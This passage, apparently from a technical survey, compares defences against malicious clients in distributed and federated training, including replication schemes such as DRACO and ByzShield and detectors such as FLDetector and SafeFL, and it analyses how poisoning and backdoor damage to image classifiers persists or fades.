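Suppose at most $f$ clients are malicious and the server sends the same computation to $f+1$ clients, so at least one of them is honest. If all the answers agree, they match the honest client's answer and are correct. A false answer always causes a disagreement, but the server may not be able to tell which answer is correct. With $f = 1$, it has only two answers, say 0.3 and 0.8, and either could be false.

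If $2f+1$ clients do the same computation and at most $f$ of them are malicious, at least $f+1$ honest clients return the same answer. The majority answer is therefore correct, and any client that gave a different answer is malicious. With only $2f$ copies, $f$ honest and $f$ malicious clients could produce a tie.

With two malicious clients, the server needs three copies of a computation to detect a false answer and five to correct it. With 20, it needs 21 and 41. These counts depend on the number of malicious clients, not their share of the federation, so replication takes a lot of computation in large groups even when attackers are rare.

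### DRACO and exact recovery

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a training system based on the majority vote. It is designed for a data centre, where the server owns the training data and divides each batch among machines called compute nodes. In ordinary training with $P$ nodes and a batch of $B$ examples, each node computes the gradients for $B/P$ examples and sends their sum to the server. In DRACO, each node processes $rB/P$ examples, where $r$ is the average number of nodes that compute each gradient.

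In the repetition code, the simpler of its two schemes, the server divides the nodes into groups of $r = 2f+1$. All nodes in a group compute the gradients for the same part of the batch and send the sum. For each group, the server keeps the sum that the majority sent, then adds these sums together.

For example, 15 nodes with at most one attacker form five groups of three. With a batch of 15 examples, each group receives three, so every node computes three gradients instead of one. Suppose the model has a single parameter and the correct sums for the five groups are 0.6, −0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 1.5, which gives an average gradient of 0.1. One node in the second group multiplies its answer by −100 and sends 30. The server receives −0.3, 30 and −0.3 from that group and keeps −0.3. The total is still 1.5, so the server takes the same step as it would have without an attack. Averaging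 the three answers instead would have given 9.8 for the group and an average gradient of 0.77.

A second attacker in a different group would also be outvoted, but two attackers in the same group could win the vote by submitting the same false gradient. If the attackers were placed at random, the chance of two sharing a group would be one in seven. DRACO's guarantee covers every possible placement, so tolerating two attackers requires five copies of each gradient, with the nodes divided into three groups of five.

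Chen and colleagues prove that exact recovery requires $r \ge 2f+1$ ($r \ge 2s+1$ in their notation), however the nodes encode their answers and the server decodes them, so no other scheme can give the same guarantee with less work. The reason is again that a tie is possible. If only $2f$ nodes compute a certain gradient, the $f$ malicious ones can all behave as if it had a different value, and the server cannot determine which half is honest.

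If the server recovers the correct sum in every step, it trains exactly the model it would have trained without an attack. The runs with and without the attack start from the same model and use the same batches, so they have the same model after the first step, the same gradients in the second step, and so on. Any proof that the original training method converges still applies. The result also holds for neural networks, because it does not depend on the shape of the loss function.

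DRACO recovers accuracy more fully than removing a malicious client does in ordinary federated learning. When a DRACO node sends a false gradient, honest nodes in its group have already computed the correct one from the same examples, so the model loses no data. The server adds up the correct gradients instead of taking a median, so it also avoids the accuracy loss from a defensive rule. DRACO therefore matches the full-federation baseline, and all three parts of the accuracy gap (lost data, defensive rule and residual harm) are zero.

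The repetition code requires the number of nodes to be a multiple of $2f+1$. DRACO's second scheme, the cyclic code, avoids this requirement by arranging the gradients in a circle and giving each node $2f+1$ neighbouring ones. Each node sends a single weighted sum of its gradients. The weights come from a Fourier matrix and make all honest messages satisfy $2f$ linear equations. If no more than $f$ nodes send false messages, the server can identify them from the way the equations are violated. It discards their messages and reconstructs the full sum from the others. The cyclic code uses as many copies as the repetition code, but its encoding and decoding are more complicated.

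### The price of exact recovery

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO by training ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with a cluster of 45 nodes in Amazon's cloud. Each step had one, three or five randomly chosen attackers, which in one of the attacks multiplied their gradients by −100. DRACO reached 90% test accuracy with each number of attackers. A server using the geometric median, which is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates, never reached 90%. It reached 88%, but took 4.2 to 5.5 times as long as DRACO's repetition code. Since the median fell short of 90% even with one attacker among 45 nodes, much of the shortfall probably came from the median itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that it loses information about some of the gradients.

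They also measured the time per step for ResNet-152, a much larger network, with five attackers that sent constant vectors. The totals below are the sums of their figures.

| Seconds per step | Plain averaging | DRACO, repetition code | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing gradients | 1.64 | 20.81 | 1.72 |
| Communication | 27.99 | 39.36 | 39.74 |
| Encoding and combining | 0.09 | 7.98 | 212.31 |
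| Total | 29.72 | 68.15 | 253.77 |

Computing the gradients with DRACO took almost 13 times as long as in plain training, mostly because tolerating five attackers requires at least 11 copies of each gradient. The whole step took only 2.3 times as long, because communication took up most of the time in this cluster. DRACO was much faster than the geometric median, but the geometric median is slow to compute, and DRACO would compare less favorably with a faster rule.

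The balance changes when clients do the computation on their own devices, because an elevenfold increase in work would burden a phone more than a rented server. In a federation with 20 malicious clients out of 100, each client would have to do 41 times the normal work. With seven attackers among 15 nodes, the largest possible minority, every node must process the entire batch, so the nodes no longer divide the work.

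### Checking at random

Most of these copies are unnecessary when no client sends a false gradient. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) therefore starts with $f+1$ copies and requests another $f$ only if the answers disagree. The majority of the $2f+1$ answers then gives the correct gradient and identifies at least one malicious client, which the server expels. Expulsions can happen at most $f$ times, so over a long training run the average is close to $f+1$ copies per gradient, about half as many as DRACO uses.

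The nodes do not need to send every copy separately. In an example with three nodes, at most one of them malicious, each node computes two of the gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ and sends one combination of them:

$$c_1 = g_1 + 2g_2, \qquad c_2 = g_3 - g_2, \qquad c_3 = -g_1 - 2g_3.$$

The server can calculate the total $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$ from any two of the messages, as $c_1 + c_2$, $-(c_2 + c_3)$ or $(c_1 - c_3)/2$. If one message is false, the three results disagree, and the server requests more copies to find out which client sent the false message.

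With $f$ malicious nodes, a scheme that must be correct in every round needs at least $f+1$ copies of each gradient, because $f$ copies could all come from malicious nodes. Gupta and Vaidya get below this limit by accepting some false updates. In their randomised scheme, nodes normally compute each gradient only once. After receiving the answers, the server checks the round with probability $q$ by asking for further copies. It waits until then because a malicious node that knew about a check in advance could restrict its false gradients to unchecked rounds.

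Take $f = 2$ and checks in 10% of rounds. A round without a check needs one computation per gradient, and a check without a mismatch needs three, so the expected work is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$$

computations per gradient. DRACO would need five in every round. A mismatch can raise the number to five for the round in which it occurs, and even if every check found one, the average would be only 1.4. Gupta and Vaidya express the cost as efficiency, the number of gradients used divided by the number computed. Their lower bound for this example is $1 - 0.1 \times 4/5 = 0.92$. This is an average of the efficiencies of individual rounds, so it is not simply the inverse of the average work.

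A malicious node that returns false results in a fraction $p$ of rounds remains undetected after $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1 - qp)^t$. With $q = 0.1$, a node that returns false results in every round has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of escaping detection for 50 rounds. If it does so in half of the rounds, the probability is about 8%. Attackers can therefore stay in the system longer by attacking less often, but any node that keeps returning false results will eventually be checked in a round when it does so.

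### Errors made before the attacker is expelled

If the server checks 10% of rounds, a node that sends false updates every round corrupts nine updates on average before it is caught. Gupta and Vaidya argue in a footnote that these errors do no lasting harm if training converges from any starting point, because after the last false update the server continues ordinary training from the damaged model.

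For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and its error is $w^2/2$, which is smallest at $w = 0$. Each honest round moves $w$ a tenth of the way towards zero. If attackers push $w$ from 1 to 1,000 before the server expels them, it takes 110 honest rounds to bring $w$ below 0.01. Without the attack, it would have taken 44. The attack delayed training by 66 rounds but did not change the final result.

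Gupta and Vaidya do not prove the claim, and it relies on several conditions. The error function must have a minimum that training reaches from any starting point, as strongly convex functions do with suitable step sizes. The number of false updates must be finite, which holds if every attacker either stops sending them or leaves. If the step size decreases during training, it must decrease slowly enough for the model to return from wherever the attackers left it, which the usual proofs ensure by requiring the step sizes to add up to infinity. Enough rounds must also remain for the model to recover.

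Neural networks do not satisfy the first condition, and training from a damaged model may lead to a different minimum. When that condition fails, Gupta and Vaidya's definition of exact fault tolerance requires only convergence to a local minimum, which may have lower test accuracy than the model from an undisturbed run. A backdoor could also persist after the attacker leaves, because honest training may not penalize it. DRACO avoids this problem because false gradients never enter the model.

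Gupta and Vaidya suggest adapting $q$ to the current loss, so the server checks almost every round when the loss is high and few rounds when it is low. This makes sense for attacks that raise the loss, but a backdoor barely affects the loss, so it would not trigger more checks. Errors near the end of training have the least time to fade, so a server that trains for a fixed number of rounds has good reason to check all of the last ones.

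### Fewer copies and some corrupted votes

Later systems still replicate computations in every round but use fewer copies than exact recovery requires. Attackers then win some of the majority votes, so the server limits the damage by applying a robust rule, such as the median, to the winning answers.

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) builds on DRACO and assigns nodes to groups at random. With 45 nodes, five of them attackers, and each computation given to three nodes, the server obtains 15 votes, one from each group. Attackers hold a majority in 0.43 groups on average, so the corrupted share falls from 11% of the nodes to 3% of the votes.

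Rajput and colleagues tested this set-up against the "a little is enough" attack, in which malicious nodes estimate the mean and spread of the honest gradients and send values slightly away from the mean. On CIFAR-10, three robust rules reached between 43% and 45% accuracy without replication and between 77% and 86% with DETOX, where the median gave the best result.

DETOX's theoretical guarantee requires about $3 + 2\log_2 f$ copies. With 100 attackers among 10,000 nodes, DETOX needs 17 copies and DRACO needs 201. But the guarantee assumes that attackers are randomly placed and make up at most about one node in 80. Five attackers out of 45 is far above that limit, so the theory doesn't cover the accuracy figures, which are experimental results.

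It is a strong assumption that attackers are placed at random. If an adversary can choose which nodes to take over, it can put two attackers in each of two groups of three and control two of the 15 votes. This corrupts 13% of the votes, compared with 11% without replication.

*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) uses an assignment designed for this kind of adversary. It splits the batch into more parts and distributes them so that any two nodes share few parts. In one arrangement, each of 15 nodes receives five of 25 parts, and each part goes to three nodes. Any two nodes share at most one part, so two colluding attackers can outvote the third node on at most one of the 25 parts. In DETOX's fixed groups, the same two attackers could control a fifth of the batch.

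*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes Aspis, which gives every possible group of three nodes its own part of the batch and uses their answers to identify attackers. The server records which pairs of nodes agree on all the parts they share. Honest nodes always agree with one another, so they form a large group in which every pair agrees. If each attacker independently returns wrong answers for all its parts, there is only one largest group of this kind, and the server expels every node outside it.

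Colluding attackers can make this test ambiguous. In an example with seven nodes, nodes 1, 2 and 3 are malicious and disagree only with nodes 4, 5 and 6. Nodes 1, 2, 3 and 7 agree with one another, and so do nodes 4, 5, 6 and 7. The server can't determine which group is honest, so it falls back on majority votes and the median. But the attackers must limit their lies to keep up this deception, which limits how many votes they can win.

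The table below gives the largest share of gradients that attackers can corrupt in a 15-node cluster when they choose which nodes to occupy. The three replicated schemes use three copies, so each node does the same amount of gradient computation in all of them. The figures for Aspis follow from its worst-case formula, and the others come from the ByzShield paper.

| Malicious nodes | No replication | Fixed groups (DETOX) | ByzShield | Aspis |
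|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

ByzShield does better than unreplicated gradients only with up to five attackers. With six or seven, the attackers win so many votes that replication makes the result worse. Fixed groups do no better than unreplicated gradients with any of these numbers of attackers, although they do well when attackers are placed at random.

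Experiments on CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern. With 25 nodes and five copies, ByzShield was on average at least 20% more accurate than either DETOX or the plain median under the "a little is enough" attack. With three attackers that reversed their gradients, the plain median was more accurate than DETOX, consistent with their corrupted shares of 12% and 20%, respectively. With nine such attackers, DETOX stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

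ByzShield's better protection makes training slower. In the run with three attackers, training took 10.8 hours, compared with 4 hours for DETOX and 3.1 hours for the plain median. Each ByzShield node sends a separate gradient for every part it processes, whereas nodes in the other two systems send only one. With 15 nodes, Aspis needs 455 parts, so the batch size must be a multiple of 455. Large batches can slow down training and make the model less accurate on new data. Konstantinidis and colleagues developed a variant, Aspis+, that uses far fewer parts and reshuffles the nodes in every round. It handles weaker attacks, in which the malicious nodes stay the same for a while, and it found all the malicious nodes within about five rounds.

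None of these three systems offers DRACO's guarantee of an identical model. When they take the median of the winning votes, they can lose accuracy even if every vote is correct. The comparisons above are also between defences, so a lead of 20% does not mean the model has returned to its attack-free accuracy.

### Private data and answers that do not match

All these systems assume the server can send any part of the training data to any node. Federated learning rules this out because the data must stay with the clients. If six hospitals wanted to correct the errors of one malicious member by majority vote, each patient's record would have to go to at least two other hospitals, and the malicious hospital would receive copies of other hospitals' records. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that DETOX does not preserve privacy and leave a federated version to future work. Konstantinidis and colleagues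 say that Aspis and the methods they compare it with do not apply to federated learning.

Even if clients shared their data, replication would check only whether they computed correctly, not whether the data were correct. If a malicious client supplies images with false labels, every honest client that processes them will return the same harmful gradient, and the vote will be unanimous. Gupta and Vaidya point out that when nodes hold their own data, the server must validate the data as well as the gradients. The server could instead hand out public data for occasional checks, but a malicious client could process that data honestly and falsify only the updates from its private data.

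Replication is therefore best suited to cases where one organisation owns the data but does not fully trust the machines that process them, such as rented servers. It could also work for clients that already hold copies of the same data.

Honest clients given the same computation must return identical updates. In federated averaging, a client usually takes many steps on randomly chosen batches, so two honest clients with the same data and starting model will send different updates. The server can prevent this by prescribing the order of the examples, the number of steps and the seed for any other random choices.

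Differences in hardware are harder to eliminate. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries may add up a gradient in different orders, and the discrepancies can grow over many steps of local training. A server that requires exact equality might then find no majority even though every client is honest. DETOX, for example, replaces the answer with zero in that case.

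Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that all honest nodes in their cluster returned exactly the same gradients. Where this is impossible, they suggest grouping answers that are almost equal and choosing the majority from those groups. But an attacker can then shift its answer within the range that counts as almost equal in every round, so the final model is no longer guaranteed to be identical to the attack-free one.

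### Overlapping test groups

A server can still use overlapping groups without moving any data by testing combinations of the clients' ordinary updates. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. This prevents the server from reconstructing a client's private data from its individual update, but it also hides which client sent a harmful one.

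FedGT adapts group testing, a method for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. Each client trains once on its own data, and its update goes into the sums of several groups. The server tests each sum for signs of an attack and uses the pattern of results to work out which clients are malicious. It then excludes those clients and averages the remaining updates through secure aggregation.

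One of the paper's examples has five clients and two groups, the first with clients 1, 2 and 4 and the second with clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group tests positive and the tests are reliable, clients 2, 3 and 5 must be honest, and at least one of clients 1 and 4 is malicious. The server would need another group to tell those two apart.

The method works only if some groups contain no malicious clients. If all groups test positive, FedGT flags every client, and nobody remains to train the model. In the five-client example, the probability that both groups contain a malicious client is 20% if one randomly chosen client is malicious and 80% if two are. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore recommend calculating in advance how many malicious clients a set of groups can handle before it becomes too likely that every group contains one.

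Overlapping groups also weaken privacy, because the server can add and subtract their sums. If one group contains clients 1, 2 and 3 and another contains clients 1, 2, 3 and 4, the difference between the two sums is client 4's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues show that the level of privacy depends on the smallest number of clients whose summed updates the server can isolate this way. In the five-client example that number is three, so each client has the same privacy as in secure aggregation among three clients. Malicious updates would be easiest to find if each client were its own group, but the server would then see every client's update. A single group of all the clients would provide the most privacy but would not let the server identify which clients were malicious.

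In an experiment with 15 clients on CIFAR-10, some clients changed the labels of their images to make the model confuse particular classes. FedGT reduced the success of this attack much more than a version of the geometric median that also works with secure aggregation. Unlike DRACO, FedGT has no honest copies to replace the updates it removes, so at best it should match the honest-only baseline.

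FedGT's group test cannot prove that a client lied, as a comparison of identical computations can. The server has to infer an attack from the properties of a sum in which honest updates dilute the malicious one, and larger groups make this harder. The experiments cover data poisoning, where a malicious client sends the same update to all its groups. A client that can send any update could submit a harmless one for the tests and a harmful one for the final average, and secure aggregation would hide the switch.

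## Detecting and excluding malicious clients during training

In most federations each client trains on its own data, so the server has no second copy of an update to check it against. The server can still compare the update with the same client's earlier ones or with other clients' updates from that round, or test it on data of its own. None of these checks proves that a client is malicious, so the server may miss a careful attacker or exclude an honest client. These two errors lower accuracy in different ways.

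### Comparing a client with its own past

*FLDetector* (2022) describes a server that predicts every update before it arrives. An honest client's data stay the same from round to round. Apart from the random choice of batches, its update changes only because the global model has moved, and the server can estimate that change. If $\Delta_i^t$ is client $i$'s update in round $t$, the prediction is

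$$\hat\Delta_i^t = \Delta_i^{t-1} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The matrix $\hat H_t$ estimates how much an update changes when the model changes by a given amount. The server calculates it from the recent history of the global model using L-BFGS, a standard method for estimating curvature with little computation. The same matrix is used for all clients.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and an honest client sends the update $0.1(3 - w)$, which is 0.2 at $w = 1$. The global model then moves to $w = 1.5$. The update falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in $w$, so the server predicts $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$, which is what the client sends. An attacker that multiplies this honest update by −100 sends −20 in the first round. The server predicts −20.05 for the second round but receives −15.

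The server measures how far each client's update is from the one it predicted, scales the distances so that rounds are comparable, and averages them over the latest rounds to give each client a suspicion score. If the scores form more than one group, the server splits the clients into two groups, removes the one with the higher scores, and restarts training with the rest to discard the effects of attacks made before detection. *FLDetector* compares the result with the same-rule baseline. The aim is to remove most attackers and let a robust aggregation rule handle the others.

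A client that trains normally on falsified labels should be harder to detect by checking how predictable its updates are. Its dataset is fixed, so its updates are about as predictable as an honest client's.

### Grouping updates that resemble one another

A second approach is to look for groups among the updates from a single round. Many such defences keep the largest group, which fails when attackers outnumber honest clients. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids having to decide which group is honest. Its servers average each group separately and send each group's model back only to its own members. Malicious updates then mostly affect other malicious clients, even when attackers are a majority.

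To group clients, the servers first calculate a similarity score for every pair of updates, based on both direction and size, and describe each client by its list of scores. They then group these lists, instead of the updates, using DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points lying close together. Two honest clients with different data may send rather different updates but still have similar lists of scores, so Wang and colleagues expect the lists to separate honest clients from attackers better than the updates would when data are uneven.

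Under untargeted attacks on two MNIST-style datasets and CIFAR-10, the average accuracy gap between MUDGUARD and the honest-only baseline was about 0.8%. Targeted attacks succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time. MUDGUARD also adds random noise to protect privacy, so the gap may include some accuracy lost to the noise. Several servers group the updates using encrypted shares of them, which adds time and communication. A round of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 48 seconds and 5,909 megabytes of communication, compared with 24 seconds and 758 megabytes without protection.

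Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an honest client is occasionally grouped with the attackers. The honest group then loses that client's data, and the client receives a poisoned model. The client may also lose its privacy, because the attackers can subtract their own updates from the group's total to recover the client's update. The added noise is meant to prevent this.

### Testing updates on the server's own data

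FLTrust, an earlier defence, trains a model update on a small clean dataset held by the server and accepts a client's update if it points in roughly the same direction. But the dataset must resemble the clients' data, which federated learning is supposed to keep from the server.

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, propose generating synthetic test data instead. Their method, SafeFL, first collects the global models from the early rounds of training (the first 25 on CIFAR-10). In each of these rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity and averages only the largest group, on the assumption that most clients are honest.

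After round 25, the server creates 100 artificial examples, starting from arbitrary ones. It picks a stored global model, trains it on the examples for 15 steps, and measures the distance between the result and the global model that the federation reached 15 rounds later. It then adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce this distance. On CIFAR-10, it repeats these steps 5,000 times. The finished examples only have to push a model in the same direction as real training did, so they need not look like anyone's photographs.

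From then on, the server calculates the loss of every client's model on these examples. A malicious model should have an unusual loss, typically a high one. In the SafeFL-CL version, the server groups the models by loss and averages those in the largest group. It excludes the other clients for that round only, because an attacker may pause its attack and a flagged client may be honest.

The quality of the artificial examples depends on the first 25 rounds of training. If attackers get into the largest group during those rounds, the examples will partly reflect their updates, and the server does not generate them again.

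### How often the detectors are wrong

Dou and colleagues compared SafeFL with FLDetector, FLTrust and other defences. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, with data distributed unevenly among the clients. They define the false positive rate as the share of honest clients that the server flags, but the published detection accuracies are consistent with the error rates only if the false positive and false negative columns are swapped. For FLDetector on STL-10, for example, they list a false positive rate of 100%, a false negative rate of 0% and a detection accuracy of 70%. Because 70% of the clients were honest, flagging every client would have given an accuracy of 30%, so FLDetector must have missed all the attackers and flagged no honest clients.

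The table below therefore uses the reverse interpretation of the columns. "Trim" is an untargeted attack that pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest updates, "scaling" is a backdoor attack with enlarged updates, and "DBA" is a backdoor attack in which the attackers split the trigger among themselves. In the mixed attacks, some malicious clients use one method and the rest use the other.

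| Attack on CIFAR-10 | FLDetector: attackers missed | FLDetector: honest clients flagged | FLDetector: accuracy | SafeFL-CL: attackers missed | SafeFL-CL: honest clients flagged | SafeFL-CL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | 77% | – | 0% | 84% |
| Trim | 2% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Scaling | 0% | 0% | 79% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| DBA | 15% | 9% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Trim and DBA | 33% | 4% | 65% | 0% | 6% | 83% |
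| Scaling and DBA | 34% | 30% | 54% | 0% | 3% | 83% |

FLDetector did well when all the attackers used the same attack, either trim or scaling, and badly when they used different ones, probably because it divides clients into two groups. If two kinds of attacker have very different suspicion scores, the kind with lower scores can end up in the honest group.

SafeFL-CL flagged no honest clients on CIFAR-10 when there was no attack. Since the server averages all the updates it keeps, the 84% accuracy in the first row is close to a full-federation baseline. Accuracy was one to five points lower under the attacks in the table. Some of that drop must come from losing the excluded clients' data. On the learning curve assumed earlier, a federation with 84% accuracy that loses 30% of its examples drops by 1.8 points even if its detector is perfect. The drop was largest under the scaling attack, where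 the detector made no errors, and only one point under the mixed attacks, where it wrongly flagged a few honest clients. Differences of a few points between these runs are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works.

There are other reasons not to rely on single entries. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes SafeFL, and every detector was run round by round, although FLDetector is designed to restart training after a removal. In the STL-10 run where FLDetector missed all the attackers, the model still reached 50% accuracy, five points more than without an attack. A second version of SafeFL flags every client whose loss is above the median, so it should flag about half of the clients even when all of them are honest, but the published rate of correct classifications in that case is 94%.

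*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found experimentally that FLDetector often failed to detect malicious clients accurately, and attributed this to the uneven data.

### What a missed attacker costs

Suppose 80 honest clients all send the same update $g$, and the server has caught 19 of 20 attackers. The one it missed sends $-100g$. The average is

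$$\frac{80g - 100g}{81} \approx -0.25g,$$

so the model moves a quarter of a normal step in the wrong direction. A detector that found 95% of the attackers has not saved this round, and if the attacker repeats its update, training fails altogether. If the missed client sends $-g$ instead, the average is $79g/81 \approx 0.98g$, and the model takes almost the same step as it would have without the attacker.

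The server can turn the first case towards the second by capping the size of updates. It shortens any update longer than the cap to exactly that length and leaves its direction alone. With a cap of $c$ times the length of $g$ and $m$ missed attackers, all pushing backwards as hard as they can, the average is

$$\frac{80 - mc}{80 + m}\,g,$$

provided $c$ is at least 1. One attacker under a cap of 5 reduces the step to $0.93g$. Five attackers reduce it to $0.65g$, and the step reverses only if $mc$ exceeds 80. A tighter cap gives more protection, but real honest updates differ in length, and a cap below the longest of them also weakens honest clients.

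Even a tight cap on update size leaves some harm, because honest updates cancel one another near the end of training while the attacker's update does not shrink. If 80 honest clients have an average error of $w^2/2$, they pull the model towards zero with an average force of $w$ each, while one undetected attacker pushes it away with a constant force of $c$. Training settles where $80w = c$. Without a cap, an attacker with $c = 100$ holds the model at $w = 1.25$. A cap of 1 reduces this to $w = 0.0125$. This cuts the excess error by a factor of 10,000, but further training cannot remove the rest.

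In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of malicious updates of roughly ordinary size. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, evenly mixed data and plain averaging. The malicious clients labelled their dog pictures as cats and then trained normally.

| Malicious clients among 50 | Drop in the share of dogs recognised |
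|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 25.4 points |
| 15 | 49.5 points |
| 20 | 69.2 points |

One missed attacker did no measurable harm, as the calculation with $-g$ would suggest. With more attackers, the damage grew faster than their number. It was hard to see in the overall accuracy, which fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% with 20 malicious clients, although by then the model recognised no dogs.

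Backdoor attacks need fewer malicious updates to get through, because training on honest clients' data does little to counteract them. This is a good reason to aggregate the remaining clients' updates with a robust rule, as *FLDetector* does, instead of returning to plain averaging.

### Honest clients expelled by mistake

If the server excludes an honest client by mistake, the model can no longer train on that client's data, so accuracy can fall even without an attack.

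The first row of the detector table shows how much accuracy can fall when honest clients are excluded. FLDetector flagged 35% of the honest clients per round, and the model reached 77% accuracy, seven points less than with SafeFL-CL, which flagged none. FLAME, a defence that groups updates and rejects the smaller groups, flagged 43% in the same benchmark and reached 72%. The learning curve implies losses of only two or three points if the excluded clients had been chosen at random. Exclusion doesn't explain the whole loss, however, because DeepSight, another defence that Dou and colleagues tested, flagged no clients and still reached only 75%.

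One reason to expect larger losses is that the excluded clients are seldom a random selection. Each of these detectors uses the majority to define a normal client. A client with unusual data sends an update that lies far from the largest group, and its model may also have a high loss on artificial examples that the server derived from the clients' average progress. FLDetector compares each client with its own past, which ought to be fairer to a client that is unusual in the same way every round. But the matrix in its prediction describes how the average update changes, so the server will keep mispredicting the updates of a client whose data give its error function a different curvature.

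Dou and colleagues divide the clients in their CIFAR-10 set-up into ten groups, and half of the images in each group belong to a single class. A detector that regularly excluded one whole group would remove only a tenth of all training images but half of the images of that group's main class. If the classes were separated so strongly that the group held every image of its main class, the detector would remove that class completely.

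Excluding a client for only one round at a time reduces the harm from wrongly flagging honest clients, though the average error rate doesn't show by how much. SafeFL-CL flagged 6% of the 70 honest clients under one of the mixed attacks, or about four per round. If the four were different each round, every honest client still took part in about 94% of the rounds and the model lost almost nothing, but if they were always the same four, the model lost all their data. An operator can tell these cases apart by counting how often the server rejects each client and checking the accuracy on each class.

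More information about clients can also reduce wrongful exclusion. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes a method for finding attackers after someone discovers an input that the model misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, the method flagged no honest clients. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input flagged more than 10% of them (at least eight), because some honest clients are indistinguishable from attackers on that input alone.

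### When clean rounds erase earlier damage

A server that excludes attackers only after some of their updates have entered the global model can simply continue training. The damage fades only if the honest clients' data produce updates that counteract it.

Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the attacked model and the model that the same training would have produced without the attack. In a clean round, both models take a step of size $\eta$ down the honest clients' average error. The steps differ only because the gradient is different at the two models, and for small differences this gives

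$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta_t.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H$ is the Hessian, which measures how fast the gradient changes in every direction. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derive a version for clients that take many local steps. The damage shrinks quickly where the honest error curves steeply, but doesn't change where the error is flat, because $H\delta_t$ is zero there.

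For example, suppose the model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, the honest clients' error is $x^2/2$, and each round uses a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$. An attack moves the model from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. After 44 clean rounds, $x$ is below 0.01 and $y$ is still 1. Accuracy on ordinary data has recovered because $y$ doesn't affect it, but if $y$ controls how the model reacts to an attacker's trigger, the backdoor is intact. Damage to a parameter with a hundredth of $x$'s curvature would fade by only 0.1% per round and take about 4,600 rounds to shrink to a hundredth of its original size.

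Further training with honest clients can usually repair the damage from Tolpegin and colleagues' label-flipping attack. The honest clients had many correctly labelled images of dogs, so a model that called dogs cats had a high error on their data. In one set of experiments, the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds, and in another, only after that. When they stopped early, the model usually recovered quickly and finished at about the level of the full-federation baseline, though a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to reach that level. Attacks in the late rounds did the most harm because no clean rounds followed to repair it. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that an attacker should target the end of training.

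*DeFL*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues, builds on the finding that neural networks appear to have critical learning periods, early phases in which even small gradient errors permanently lower final accuracy. The server therefore tries to detect these periods and adjusts how it removes suspected clients. If this is right, 100 rounds without malicious updates would improve final accuracy less at the end of training than at the start.

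The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Tolpegin and colleagues tested mild attacks with mostly honest clients and evenly mixed data, and most clients kept training the model on correct labels even during the first 75 rounds. A stronger attack could leave the model where further training leads to a worse minimum. Their experiments show that early damage can disappear completely, but don't rule out that it sometimes persists.

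### Targeted damage after the attackers have left

Sun and colleagues studied damage that is harder to remove. Their attackers train the model to misclassify a few specific images that no honest client holds. Ten devices train in each round, and five of them are malicious in about one round in ten. The other rounds have no malicious devices, so the experiment directly shows how long the effect of each attack lasts.

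With a single target image, neither the median nor the trimmed mean brought the model's confidence in the wrong answer below 50% within ten clean rounds. With ten target images, the attack wore off sooner, because teaching the model ten wrong answers changes more parameters and makes it harder for all the changes to lie in flat directions. The table gives the number of clean rounds until the model assigned the attacker's labels to no more of the ten images than its ordinary error rate would explain.

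| Server's rule | Fashion-MNIST, even data | Fashion-MNIST, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% cut from each end | 7 | 9 | 8 | more than 10 |
| Trimmed mean, 40% cut from each end | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Recovery takes longer when data is unevenly distributed across clients. Sun and colleagues explain that a client with data from only a few classes trains only some of the parameters, so its error is flat in more directions of parameter space. Because the attackers return every ten rounds on average, a model that needs eight or nine clean rounds to recover is still affected by the attack for most of its training.

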